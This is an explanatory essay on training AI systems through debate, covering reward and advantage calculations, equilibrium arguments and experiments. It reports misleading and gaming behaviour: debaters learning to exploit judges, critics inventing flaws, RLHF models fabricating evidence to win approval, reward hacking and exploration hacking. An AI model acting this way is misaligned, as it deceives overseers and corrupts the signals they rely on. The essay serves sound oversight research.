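# What AI debaters learn from win-or-lose training beyond the judge's verdicts

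## What reaches a debater during training

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems to give honest answers to questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about a question, a judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for training methods that use AI systems to help people supervise AI systems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a version in which the two systems argue about whether a single AI output is correct.

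The 2018 proposal uses debates to train models by changing their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The phrase "AI debate" also covers a way of getting better answers from models that have already been trained. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that researchers have now used debate to train language models, and that accuracy improved but some debaters learned to exploit their judge.

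During training, a debater receives a number that depends on whether a judge, who is sometimes wrong, declared it the winner. This reward does not directly measure honesty, yet advocates of debate expect the training to produce honest argument. Knowing exactly what a debater receives helps in assessing whether that expectation is reasonable.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version in Irving and colleagues' proposal has five steps.

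1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

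The transcript of a debate is everything the judge can see of it, and the verdict is the judge's decision. The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language, such as to favour whoever said "the most useful true thing".

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument the debaters chose to pursue, not a full list of considerations. The hope that this is enough rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

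Many recent experiments use a lopsided version of debate, in which one debater, the proposer, gives an answer and the other, the critic, attacks it. A sample debate in the slides of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, runs roughly as follows. One debater claims that it can reverse the one-way function on which Bitcoin relies, using an invented technique with an impressive name. Its opponent objects that the technique would fail too often to be useful. When the first debater insists that it always works, the opponent supplies a list of inputs and predicts that the program will fail on at least one of them or not finish within an hour. The first debater hands over the program, and even a judge who knows no cryptography can see that it does not work.

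In the symmetric game, a debater never has to lie, because if it thinks its opponent's answer is right, it can give the same answer and compete to defend it better. In the other version, the critic gains only when the judge turns against the proposer, so it has to argue against the proposer even when the proposer is right.

Irving and colleagues note that after training, it is enough to have a debater state its answer and to use that answer without holding the debate. People would then rely on an answer that no opponent has attacked and no judge has read.

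### How a verdict changes a model

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model as both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model does the judging.) The judge was a smaller, weaker model whose weights stayed frozen. It voted eight times on each transcript, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The two rewards add up to one, but subtracting a half from each would make the game zero-sum without changing either debater's best strategy.

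A reward says little by itself, since some questions are easy to win on. A common method in reinforcement learning is to compare it with what other attempts at the same question earned in the same role. The difference is the advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward for the same question and role

Suppose the model debates one question four times, and the proposer earns 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. The average is 0.50, so the proposal that earned 0.75 has an advantage of +0.25. The critic's rewards in the same four debates are 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, again with an average of 0.50, so the critique that earned 0.25 has an advantage of −0.25. The learning algorithm shifts the weights to make that proposal more likely and that critique less likely. In symbols, the standard update is

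change in weights ∝ sum over attempts of [ advantage × ∇ log P(text | context) ]

where P is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote, the context is what it had read beforehand, and ∇ marks the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability fastest.

A winning proposal can still have a negative advantage. On an easier question the proposer might earn 0.75, 1, 1 and 0.75, with an average of 0.875. The same six votes out of eight now give an advantage of −0.125, and the update pushes the model away from a proposal that won. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question, however right or wrong the verdicts were. A judge who is too generous by a constant amount to every attempt at a question does no harm, because the average rises with the rewards and the advantages stay the same.

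The judge may write a long evaluation before it votes, but only the votes enter the reward. The advantage is a single number applied to everything the debater wrote on that turn, so it does not separate the sentence that won the debate from the rest, or sound steps from bluster. Kenton and colleagues let both debaters reason privately before writing the text that the judge and the opponent see. Under the standard update, private reasoning that led to a winning text becomes more likely along with the text, even though the judge never saw it. Besides the votes, their rewards contained only penalties for malformed output and for critiques or rebuttals over a word limit.

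In self-play, both debaters keep learning against each other, often as one model in two roles. Irving and colleagues saw two advantages in this. Beginners face other beginners, so the game gets harder as the players improve. Shared weights also keep the opponents about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Kenton and colleagues' procedure picks one turn of the debate at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and continues the debate from each version to its own verdict. Different critiques of the same solution therefore compete with each other. Roughly half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic. Since both are the same model, whatever it learns from criticising also changes the weights it uses to write its next proposal.

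### The same record gives the same model

A debater's final weights depend only on the starting model, the learning algorithm and its random draws, the transcripts, and the rewards. If a laboratory logged every transcript and reward from a debate run in order, it could train a fresh copy of the starting model on that log, using the same algorithm and random draws but no judge or opponent, and the copy would end with exactly the same weights as the original. This would be true whether the verdicts came from a panel of experts, a careless model or coin flips, as long as the rewards were the same.

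It follows almost directly from how the update works that the judge's good intentions can affect a debater's weights only through the transcripts and rewards in training, so those intentions can't separately explain what the debater learns. The same applies to the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Even if the equilibrium is honest, it can affect debaters only through the transcripts and rewards they encounter on the way to it.

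Judge accuracy is how often the verdict agrees with the truth. If debaters learn more than judge accuracy would predict, the extra learning must come from which transcripts are produced and judged, how the verdicts are patterned across those transcripts, or how the learner generalises from them.

An opponent can influence a debater's training through the transcripts. The current debaters produce these as training runs, so a single different verdict early on changes the model and every later transcript. A proposer training alone only has to convince the judge. If a critic is learning too, a proof with a gap may win for a while, then start losing once the critic learns to point out the gap. Because the transcripts depend on what the debaters do, a strategy that no debater tries never receives a verdict. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*,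 worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain well-rewarded strategies so that training will not reinforce them.

A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether the mistakes follow a pattern, but a pattern can change what a debater learns. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right. If the 20 mistakes fall at random, they favour no style of argument on average. If all 20 go to wrong answers argued in a confident tone, confidence gets a positive advantage and training strengthens it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this kind of bias in human judgement among the problems their theory leaves open.

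How a learner generalises is the hardest of the three to determine from a log. A set of transcripts and rewards fixes the new weights, but inspecting the set does not show how those weights will behave on questions outside it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout reported that even perfectly labelled outcomes can increase a model's tendency to reward-hack, that is, to score well by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Their experiment, which did not involve debate, used a form of context distillation, in which a model writes text under a certain prompt and is then trained on that text with the prompt removed. In a later count, 32% of the reasoning traces stated an intention to pass the tests. One explanation compatible with this is that the update reinforces everything the model wrote on the way to an outcome, although the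 label covers only the outcome.

### Three things that honesty can mean

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute wants to use scalable oversight "to train honest AI systems" (Hilton, 2025, *UK AISI Alignment Team*). Whether debate training can do that depends a good deal on what "honest" means.

In its most modest sense, honesty means giving correct answers. Buhl and colleagues define it this way in their argument for the safety of a debate-trained system. Experimenters can measure it as proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's answers that match an answer key that training never uses. But this definition doesn't quite fit the everyday word. Somebody who reports their best judgement and turns out to be mistaken has not been dishonest, and a proposer can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Kenton and colleagues instructed their judge to rule on the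 final answer alone, so a verdict that followed those instructions would not penalise the proposer for the faulty reasoning.

Honesty can also mean arguing without deception, which the proposer-critic game can penalize. Suppose the proposer's solution is correct, the critic says so, and all eight votes go to the proposer. The critic scores 0. Another critique of the same solution invents a flaw, sways two votes and scores 0.25. If these are the only two critiques compared, their average score is 0.125, so the honest critique has an advantage of −0.125 and the deceptive one +0.125. Kenton and colleagues' default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but after training, critics with this prompt attacked and nitpicked just like critics whose prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution.

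Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly. They decided against it because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and because two debaters with a common interest could collude on consistent lies.

The most demanding meaning is a disposition to be honest when no judge is present, and it is the one that matters if people take the proposer's answer and skip the debate. Irving and colleagues did not design debate to make behaviour robust to new circumstances and expected to need other methods alongside it. Buhl and colleagues don't assume such a disposition either. They plan to continue debates and retraining throughout deployment, because a model that played its best strategy in training may stop doing so when conditions change. A training run can raise the proposer's accuracy while the critic still bluffs, and neither result shows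 how the model will answer when nobody is checking.

Three views of where honesty could come from remain open. One is that honesty wins if lies are harder to defend than to refute, so debaters that keep improving against each other end up arguing honestly, even though many verdicts along the way were wrong. Another is that debaters learn whatever persuades their particular judge, so they stay honest only where the judge's mistakes offer no easier way to win. The most deflationary view is that debate only makes single verdicts more accurate, and that a proposer would learn as much from any other reward of the same accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debate as a way to make verdicts more accurate, without training any debaters.

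## The case that honesty is learned because it wins

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on one claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. Where the claim is true, honest debaters beat lying ones more often than not, so training that rewards only winning should favour honesty.

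Irving and colleagues illustrate the claim with a game for human players. Two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. Each may say anything and can reveal one pixel of the real image. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who is arguing for a dog, has to deny this and says that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit everything else in the picture, and the honest debater can keep choosing where to look next. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player usually won, although they only played informally. To be fair to the liar, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, since inventing a detailed lie takes effort.

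If the claim is true, they hope for three more things:

- In every equilibrium of the game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, looking for details and counterarguments that the other has missed.
- Self-play can find something close to an equilibrium, and training stays there once it arrives.
- At equilibrium, the debaters are about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures.

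None of these hopes follows from the claim alone. Irving and colleagues could support the hope that self-play finds an honest equilibrium by pointing to its success in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2, but they knew of no theory explaining why it should converge. The hope about capability matters because developers may not adopt a safe method that gives them weaker systems. Debate places no restrictions on how the debaters are built, but a model might need more capacity to argue for an answer than to know it. Irving and colleagues suggest, however, that looking for objections to your own answer is a good way to think anyway.

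Buhl and colleagues add to the equilibrium argument the condition that, for debaters with realistic limits on computation, no dishonest answer may earn a higher reward than an honest one. They include this condition partly because of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater hides a flaw so well that an honest opponent can't find it.

Irving and colleagues let both debaters defend the same answer so that neither is forced to lie. They do this because nobody knows in advance exactly what fooling a judge would involve, and because rewarding a debater for it would amount to training it to deceive. A debater that doesn't know the answer can also say so, if it can persuade the judge that its ignorance is justified. Its opponent can win by showing that the question does have an answer. The proposer-critic version gives up part of the protection against being forced to lie, since the critic always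 has to attack.

Even where honesty wins, many truthful arguments may lead to the same correct verdict, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. A debater can choose among them for its own reasons, such as passing on information unrelated to the question. In the paper's mathematical model of a debate, small biases in a debater's reports do not change who wins, but the information they carry can add up over the rounds.

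### A game with two strategies

The equilibrium argument is easiest to check in a game where each debater either argues honestly or lies. Suppose an honest debater beats a lying one 70% of the time, so the judge gets 30% of these debates wrong. When two honest debaters or two liars meet, each wins half the time. The table shows a debater's chance of winning.

| | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
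|---|---|---|
| **Debater is honest** | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| **Debater lies** | 0.30 | 0.50 |

An honest debater wins 50% of the time against an honest opponent and 70% of the time against a liar. A lying debater wins 30% and 50% of the time, respectively. Being honest therefore raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points whatever its opponent does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The only equilibrium is for both debaters to be honest.

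The same reasoning works for any win rate above 50%. If an honest debater beats a liar with probability *p*, then switching from lying to honesty changes the chance of winning by

*p* − 0.5

against either kind of opponent. So in principle, a judge who is right only 70% of the time can train debaters to be honest all of the time.

The advantages that drive training show how this could happen. Suppose a model in self-play is honest in a share *h* of its debates. Its average reward is always 0.5, because one copy's win is the other copy's loss. The average advantages are

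honest attempt: +0.2 × (1 − *h*)

lying attempt: −0.2 × *h*

When the model is honest half the time, honest attempts have an average advantage of +0.1 and lies have −0.1. When it is honest 90% of the time, the figures are +0.02 and −0.18. A liar wins 30 of every 100 debates against an honest opponent, and those verdicts push the model toward lying, but the 70 losses outweigh them.

Once both debaters are always honest, each has an even chance of winning. Those verdicts don't favour honesty over lying, because neither debater lies. Honesty persists because a debater that began to lie would win only 30% of its debates. But a model learns only from debates that take place, so it needs to try lying now and then. When it does, it usually loses and becomes less likely to lie again.

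Honesty could lose its advantage even if it starts out ahead. Irving and colleagues worry that honest debaters might forget how to point out lies, since they no longer meet any. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. In the table, the 0.70 would fall as the honest debater lost this skill, and below 0.50 lying would become the better strategy.

Now suppose that lying wins 60% of the time from the start, perhaps because the judge prefers a tidy falsehood to a complicated truth.

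| | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater is honest** | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Debater lies** | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Lying now gains 0.1 whatever the opponent does, so the only equilibrium is for both debaters to lie. Each debater again wins 50% of the time, so nobody could tell from win rates late in training alone whether the debaters had learned to lie or to be honest. The game favours whichever strategy wins more often, and that strategy is honesty only if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

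Real debaters choose among many possible answers, and Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show how to extend the table to cover them. The larger table has a row and a column for every answer, and each cell records how a debate between two answers would turn out if both sides argued as well as possible. If chance decides who speaks first, neither debater has a built-in advantage, so at equilibrium each can expect to do as well as the other. The even win rate therefore holds beyond the example with two strategies.

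Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting when optimal play leads only to correct answers. This is easy to achieve when debaters are solving a system of equations, because anyone can check which one was right. But they warn that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win when the question is which restaurant to visit or which immigration policy is better for society.

An average win rate can hide this difference between questions. Suppose honesty wins 80% of debates on four-fifths of all questions, but only 30% on the remaining fifth. Its overall win rate is still 70%:

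0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70

A debater that can't identify the fifth of questions where lying wins does best by always being honest. One that can will lie on those questions, and more capable debaters will presumably be better at identifying them. The central claim therefore needs to hold for every question, which the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* is designed to guarantee.

### How one line of argument can stand for a whole tree

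Irving and colleagues argue that honesty can win even if the judge can't follow the full case for the honest answer. For a hard question, that case may be an enormous tree containing every relevant point, every reply to it, and so on. They argue that the judge needs to see only one path through the tree, since long arguments are usually long because they branch, and a debate follows just one branch at each turn.

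The case depends on holding debaters to what they have said. In the holiday debate between Alaska and Bali, the debater who chose Alaska loses if it switches to Hawaii, because it hasn't answered the claim that Bali is better than Alaska. A debater must also be able to win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several. Otherwise the honest debater would have to answer every point, and the debate would grow as large as the tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues note that human judges may find this single-flaw rule unnatural. A judge may still be tempted to believe a debater's emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that another of its points is misleading.

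Their example of counting prime numbers shows the method most clearly. The judge can add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime, but it can't count all the primes in a very large range. A small version of the game uses the numbers below 16, six of which are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose the proposer claims there are seven.

1. The proposer has to say how many of its seven primes are below 8. It says four, which is true. This commits it to three primes from 8 to 15.
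2. Only 11 and 13 are prime in that range, so the critic challenges it. The proposer says that there is one prime from 8 to 11, which is also true. It is now committed to two primes from 12 to 15.
3. The critic challenges 12 to 15, where the only prime is 13. The proposer says that there is one prime among 12 and 13, so it is committed to another among 14 and 15.
4. The critic challenges 14 and 15. The proposer admits that 14 is not prime, which leaves it claiming that 15 is.
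5. The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for the critic.

A proposer that gives a false total for a range must also give a false count for at least one half, because two true counts would add up to the true total. It can choose which half to falsify, but the critic can always challenge that half. If the proposer gives true counts throughout, the critic has no way to win, so the proposer's best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

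Each challenge halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers below 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) takes only a hundred challenges, and the judge still needs to test just one number. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to a long computer simulation. The debaters keep halving the stretch they disagree about until it is a single step that the judge can check.

How much the judge can learn from the path depends on who chose it. In the example, the proposer's only false claim about a single number is that 15 is prime. A critic that picked halves at random would reach 15 only one time in sixteen, and the other fifteen times the lie would go undetected without the judge making any mistake. In the game with 2<sup>100</sup> numbers, a random critic would almost never find a lone false claim. The path is good evidence about the whole tree only if the critic is skilled enough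 to take a path that exposes a lie whenever there is one. An opponent could therefore contribute to honesty in a way that a more accurate judge could not.

The critic's job is hard, though, because it has to know the true counts to tell which half to challenge, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes up to *n* bits long takes roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps. The example also relies on counts adding up. When an answer depends on weighing many kinds of evidence, a debater can summarise the evidence and let its opponent challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say that this works perfectly if the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general.

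Kovařík and Carey study a type of debate that may lack such a shortcut. Debaters in their model reveal one true fact at a time to a judge who starts with accurate background beliefs and updates them correctly. They prove that the debate leads to the truth if each debater can make at least as many arguments as there are relevant facts, since an honest debater can then reveal all of the facts itself. The proof no longer applies when the relevant facts outnumber the arguments each debater may make.

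### What perfect debaters could establish

Irving and colleagues also prove a general result about how far this method could go, using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

On its own, a judge of this kind can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater can suggest a solution for the judge to check, optimal play lets the judge answer the questions in NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Irving and colleagues compare this to ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. Adding an opponent who can reply raises the class by one level, and each further turn raises it by another. If the number of turns can grow polynomially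 with the length of the question, optimal play lets the judge answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The proof rests on a known fact about PSPACE. For every problem in the class, there is a polynomial-time judge *H* such that the answer to a question *q* is yes exactly when

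∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

The proposer can open with a statement that lets it answer whatever the critic replies, and it can keep answering this way until the judge accepts. In other words, the proposer can win the debate against any critic. Two debaters that play perfectly will therefore always bring the judge to the right verdict.

Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. If they are right, a debate between perfect players can settle questions that a single perfect player could not settle by showing the same judge a solution. This is the strongest theoretical support for the view that honesty wins. It means the judge's limits need not limit what debaters can learn.

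The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge runs its algorithm without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed protocols in which the honest debater can win with only a polynomial amount of computation.

The theorem doesn't cover real debaters, who will at best play close to optimally. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss an argument but not mislead the judge on purpose, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument". One reason for doubt is that a debater that expects to lose has little reason not to gamble. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight, which makes the expected score worse but gives some chance of winning. A losing debater might gamble by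 looking for an unusual but sound argument, or by bluffing.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested whether honesty wins in a much simpler setting, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained it in advance on random pixels and then kept it fixed. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 48.2% of the time when given four.

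Both debaters could see the whole image. The experimenters assigned one to be honest and the other to lie. Each debater named a digit, then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of six or four. They could not misreport a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

The debaters chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. They ran 10,000 trials per move and could consult the judge during the search. The liar had an advantage because the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded.

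Irving and colleagues also tried a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The judge then chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The table shows how often the judge chose the right digit, averaged over which debater moved first.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
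| Six | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| Four | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Irving and colleagues emphasise that debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These gains somewhat overstate the benefit of having debaters choose the pixels, because the judge picks from ten digits when the pixels are random and from only two when both debaters have committed to a digit. When the judge had ten digits to choose from in both cases, debate still raised its accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and by 11.5 points with four. Making the liar commit to a digit added another 14.5 and 25.5 points, respectively. This fits the argument about trees, since a liar that can change its story has many more ways to escape refutation.

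Irving and colleagues argue that the honest debater has an advantage because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. With six pixels, the liar still won on 11.1% of images. Most of its successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, so the judge's mistakes followed a pattern that a debater could learn to exploit.

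The experiment tested whether honesty is the winning strategy when both sides play nearly as well as possible. On most images it was, so a debater free to choose would have had no reason to lie on those images. But it did not test whether training makes a debater honest, because the debaters had no weights to update and the experimenters decided in advance which one would lie. Irving and colleagues reason that a debater trained all the way to optimal play would become honest if honesty beats every lie, but they say they have no theoretical guarantee that training gets that far.

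A later version of the experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, makes the 2018 result look less impressive. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. It calculates the best possible moves exactly instead of searching for good ones. It also adds a comparison that Irving and colleagues did not make, in which one player, with no opponent, names a digit and picks all four cells to convince the judge.

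With a fixed judge on the standard MNIST images, the proposer named the right digit 95.3% of the time in a debate and 90.4% of the time when it played alone. The judge was about equally accurate in both cases, at 89.9% with debate and 90.4% without. So the opponent made the proposer's answers more accurate without making the judge more accurate, as the equilibrium argument would suggest. But averaging the judge's predictions over every possible choice of four cells, with no one trying to persuade it, gave the right digit 93.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the opponent mostly kept the proposer away from rare sets of cells that fool the judge, and they doubt that the kind of reasoning behind the PSPACE result contributed much.

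They also trained judges on the games themselves, using the correct digits as labels. When these judges could see which digits the players had named, a proposer playing alone was right 94.4% of the time on MNIST, and the best version of debate did no better. They caution that images may be a special case, because random parts of a picture usually point towards the right answer, whereas random lines from a book seldom help answer a question about it.

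One of their variants comes close to the coin-flip verdicts of the two-strategy game. The second debater could name the same digit as the first, and each debater's reward depended on how much better its own digit scored with the judge. When both named the same digit, the reward was zero whatever they revealed, so neither had any reason to show the judge useful cells. The accuracy of judges that could not see the named digits fell to about 58%, close to the level for random cells. The proposer's answers were still right in 94% of two-turn debates and 89% of four-turn debates. A proposer that named a weak digit could have lost to an opponent that named a better one.

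## The case that debaters learn what persuades the judge

In the game with two strategies, training favours whichever strategy wins more often, and a debater wins by persuading one particular judge. The opposing view is that, because the reward depends only on the verdict, training strengthens whatever persuades that judge. Debaters will then be honest only where honesty is more persuasive to the judge than anything else they could say.

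People who work on debate share this worry. Irving and colleagues conceded in 2018 that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible "sounds similar to training for deception". In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment worried that, where answers are hard to check, training would make models persuasive faster than it makes them accurate. Kenton and colleagues think "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players, as they did with word limits on critiques.

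The argument only requires some persuasive habit to be easier to learn than being right. It applies even to a debater that doesn't want to deceive anyone and doesn't know its answer is wrong. A debater has to work out the right answer to each question separately, but the same confident tone or invented citation may persuade the judge on thousands of questions. Arcadia Alignment suspects that reinforcement learning may select for such "universal judge-hacking" behaviours.

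More skilful debaters may make the problem worse. In Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, the judge's mistakes were scattered when it saw random pixels but concentrated on 8s and 9s when debaters chose the pixels.

### Approval without correctness

The closest precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which, unlike debate, has no opponent to object to a model's outputs. People rate the outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly.

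In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models this way on two tasks. In one, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers then paid people to check outputs from before and after training, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Approval rose in every setting, but correctness barely changed.

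| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from general user preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

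The reading results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that the reward model was never given the story. The model being trained was given only a short opening passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Wen's team told them that the reward model's limits were part of the design, but the critics regard those limits as bugs.

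Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with general user preferences, using a newer model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they kept the newer set-up but cut the stories short again, the model learned little, but accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore can't explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, the other reading setting or the programming training, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

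After their correction, Wen and colleagues' study is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches persuasion. But the correction fits the persuasion argument's central condition quite well. A reward model that couldn't check answers against the story couldn't reliably reward correct ones, and training with one that could see the story made the model answer correctly more often.

### Random mistakes mostly slow learning

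The persuasion argument is sometimes easy to overstate, because plenty of wrong verdicts do little harm. Suppose a strategy would win a share *q* of its debates, but each verdict flips with probability *e*, whatever the debaters said. The strategy now wins if it would have won and the verdict doesn't flip, or if it would have lost and the verdict does flip. Its new win rate is

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*

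With *e* = 0.3, win rates of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.58 and 0.42. The better strategy still leads, but by 0.16 instead of 0.40. In general, the new lead is the old one times 1 − 2*e*, which is positive when *e* is below one half. At one half, every strategy wins half its debates and there is nothing to learn. Above one half, the ranking reverses.

With *e* = 0.3, the lead is smaller, so telling these two strategies apart with the same confidence takes about seven times as many debates. But given enough debates, training still favours the same strategy.

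A judge may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. For a judge who accepts or rejects a proposer's answer, the factor 1 − 2*e* becomes

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that training moves the model towards correct answers if *J* is positive, but more slowly than it would with perfect verdicts. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, it moves towards wrong answers.

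A developer who knows both error rates can even cancel their average effect on the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) takes each reward, subtracts the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and divides the result by *J*. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, an acceptance earns about 1.29 and a rejection about −0.14. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers earn 0, as they would with a perfect judge. In experiments with artificial errors, models trained on corrected rewards performed nearly as well as models trained on error-free ones.

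Reward errors can do more harm in actual training than the formula predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. In one of these studies, a model raised its score on a mathematics test from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the experimenters had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. With no flips, it reached 75.85%. But a different model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

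These results also concern errors that do not persist. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on programming problems where the experimenters redrew the flipped verdicts each time a problem came up. It cautions that such experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots", whose location a debater can learn.

### A judge who is right 95% of the time

A judge might decide every case correctly, except that it accepts any solution containing a certain line, such as a claim that an independent calculation confirmed the result. Working without a critic, a proposer might be able to solve half of its questions and add the line to one solution in ten, whether or not the solution is right. If it writes 1,000 solutions, 500 are wrong and 50 of those contain the line. The judge wrongly accepts those 50 and makes no other mistakes, so 95% of its verdicts are right.

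The table compares this judge with one who flips 30% of verdicts at random.

| | Judge who flips 30% of verdicts | Judge who always accepts one line |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are right at the start | 70% | 95% |
| Average reward for a right answer | 0.70 | 1 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer without the line | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer with the line | 0.30 | 1 |
| Verdicts that are right if every solution has the line and half are wrong | 70% | 50% |

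With the random judge, the proposer can raise its average reward only by being right more often. With the other judge, a wrong answer that includes the line gets the same reward as a right one. On questions the proposer can't solve, only the line changes the reward. At first, attempts with the line have an average advantage of +0.9, and attempts without it have −0.1. Training therefore makes the line more common until nearly every solution contains it, and the judge ends up accepting everything.

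The proposer's accuracy can fall as well. The advantage applies to everything in a solution, so when a wrong solution wins because of the line, training also reinforces its bad working. Once every solution gets a reward of 1, all the advantages are zero and the verdicts can't restore the lost accuracy.

Gupta and Joshi report an experiment of this kind on arithmetic problems. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A checker that wrongly accepted answers opening with "Certainly" left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on the product of how much a trigger raised the reward and how often the model produced it before training.

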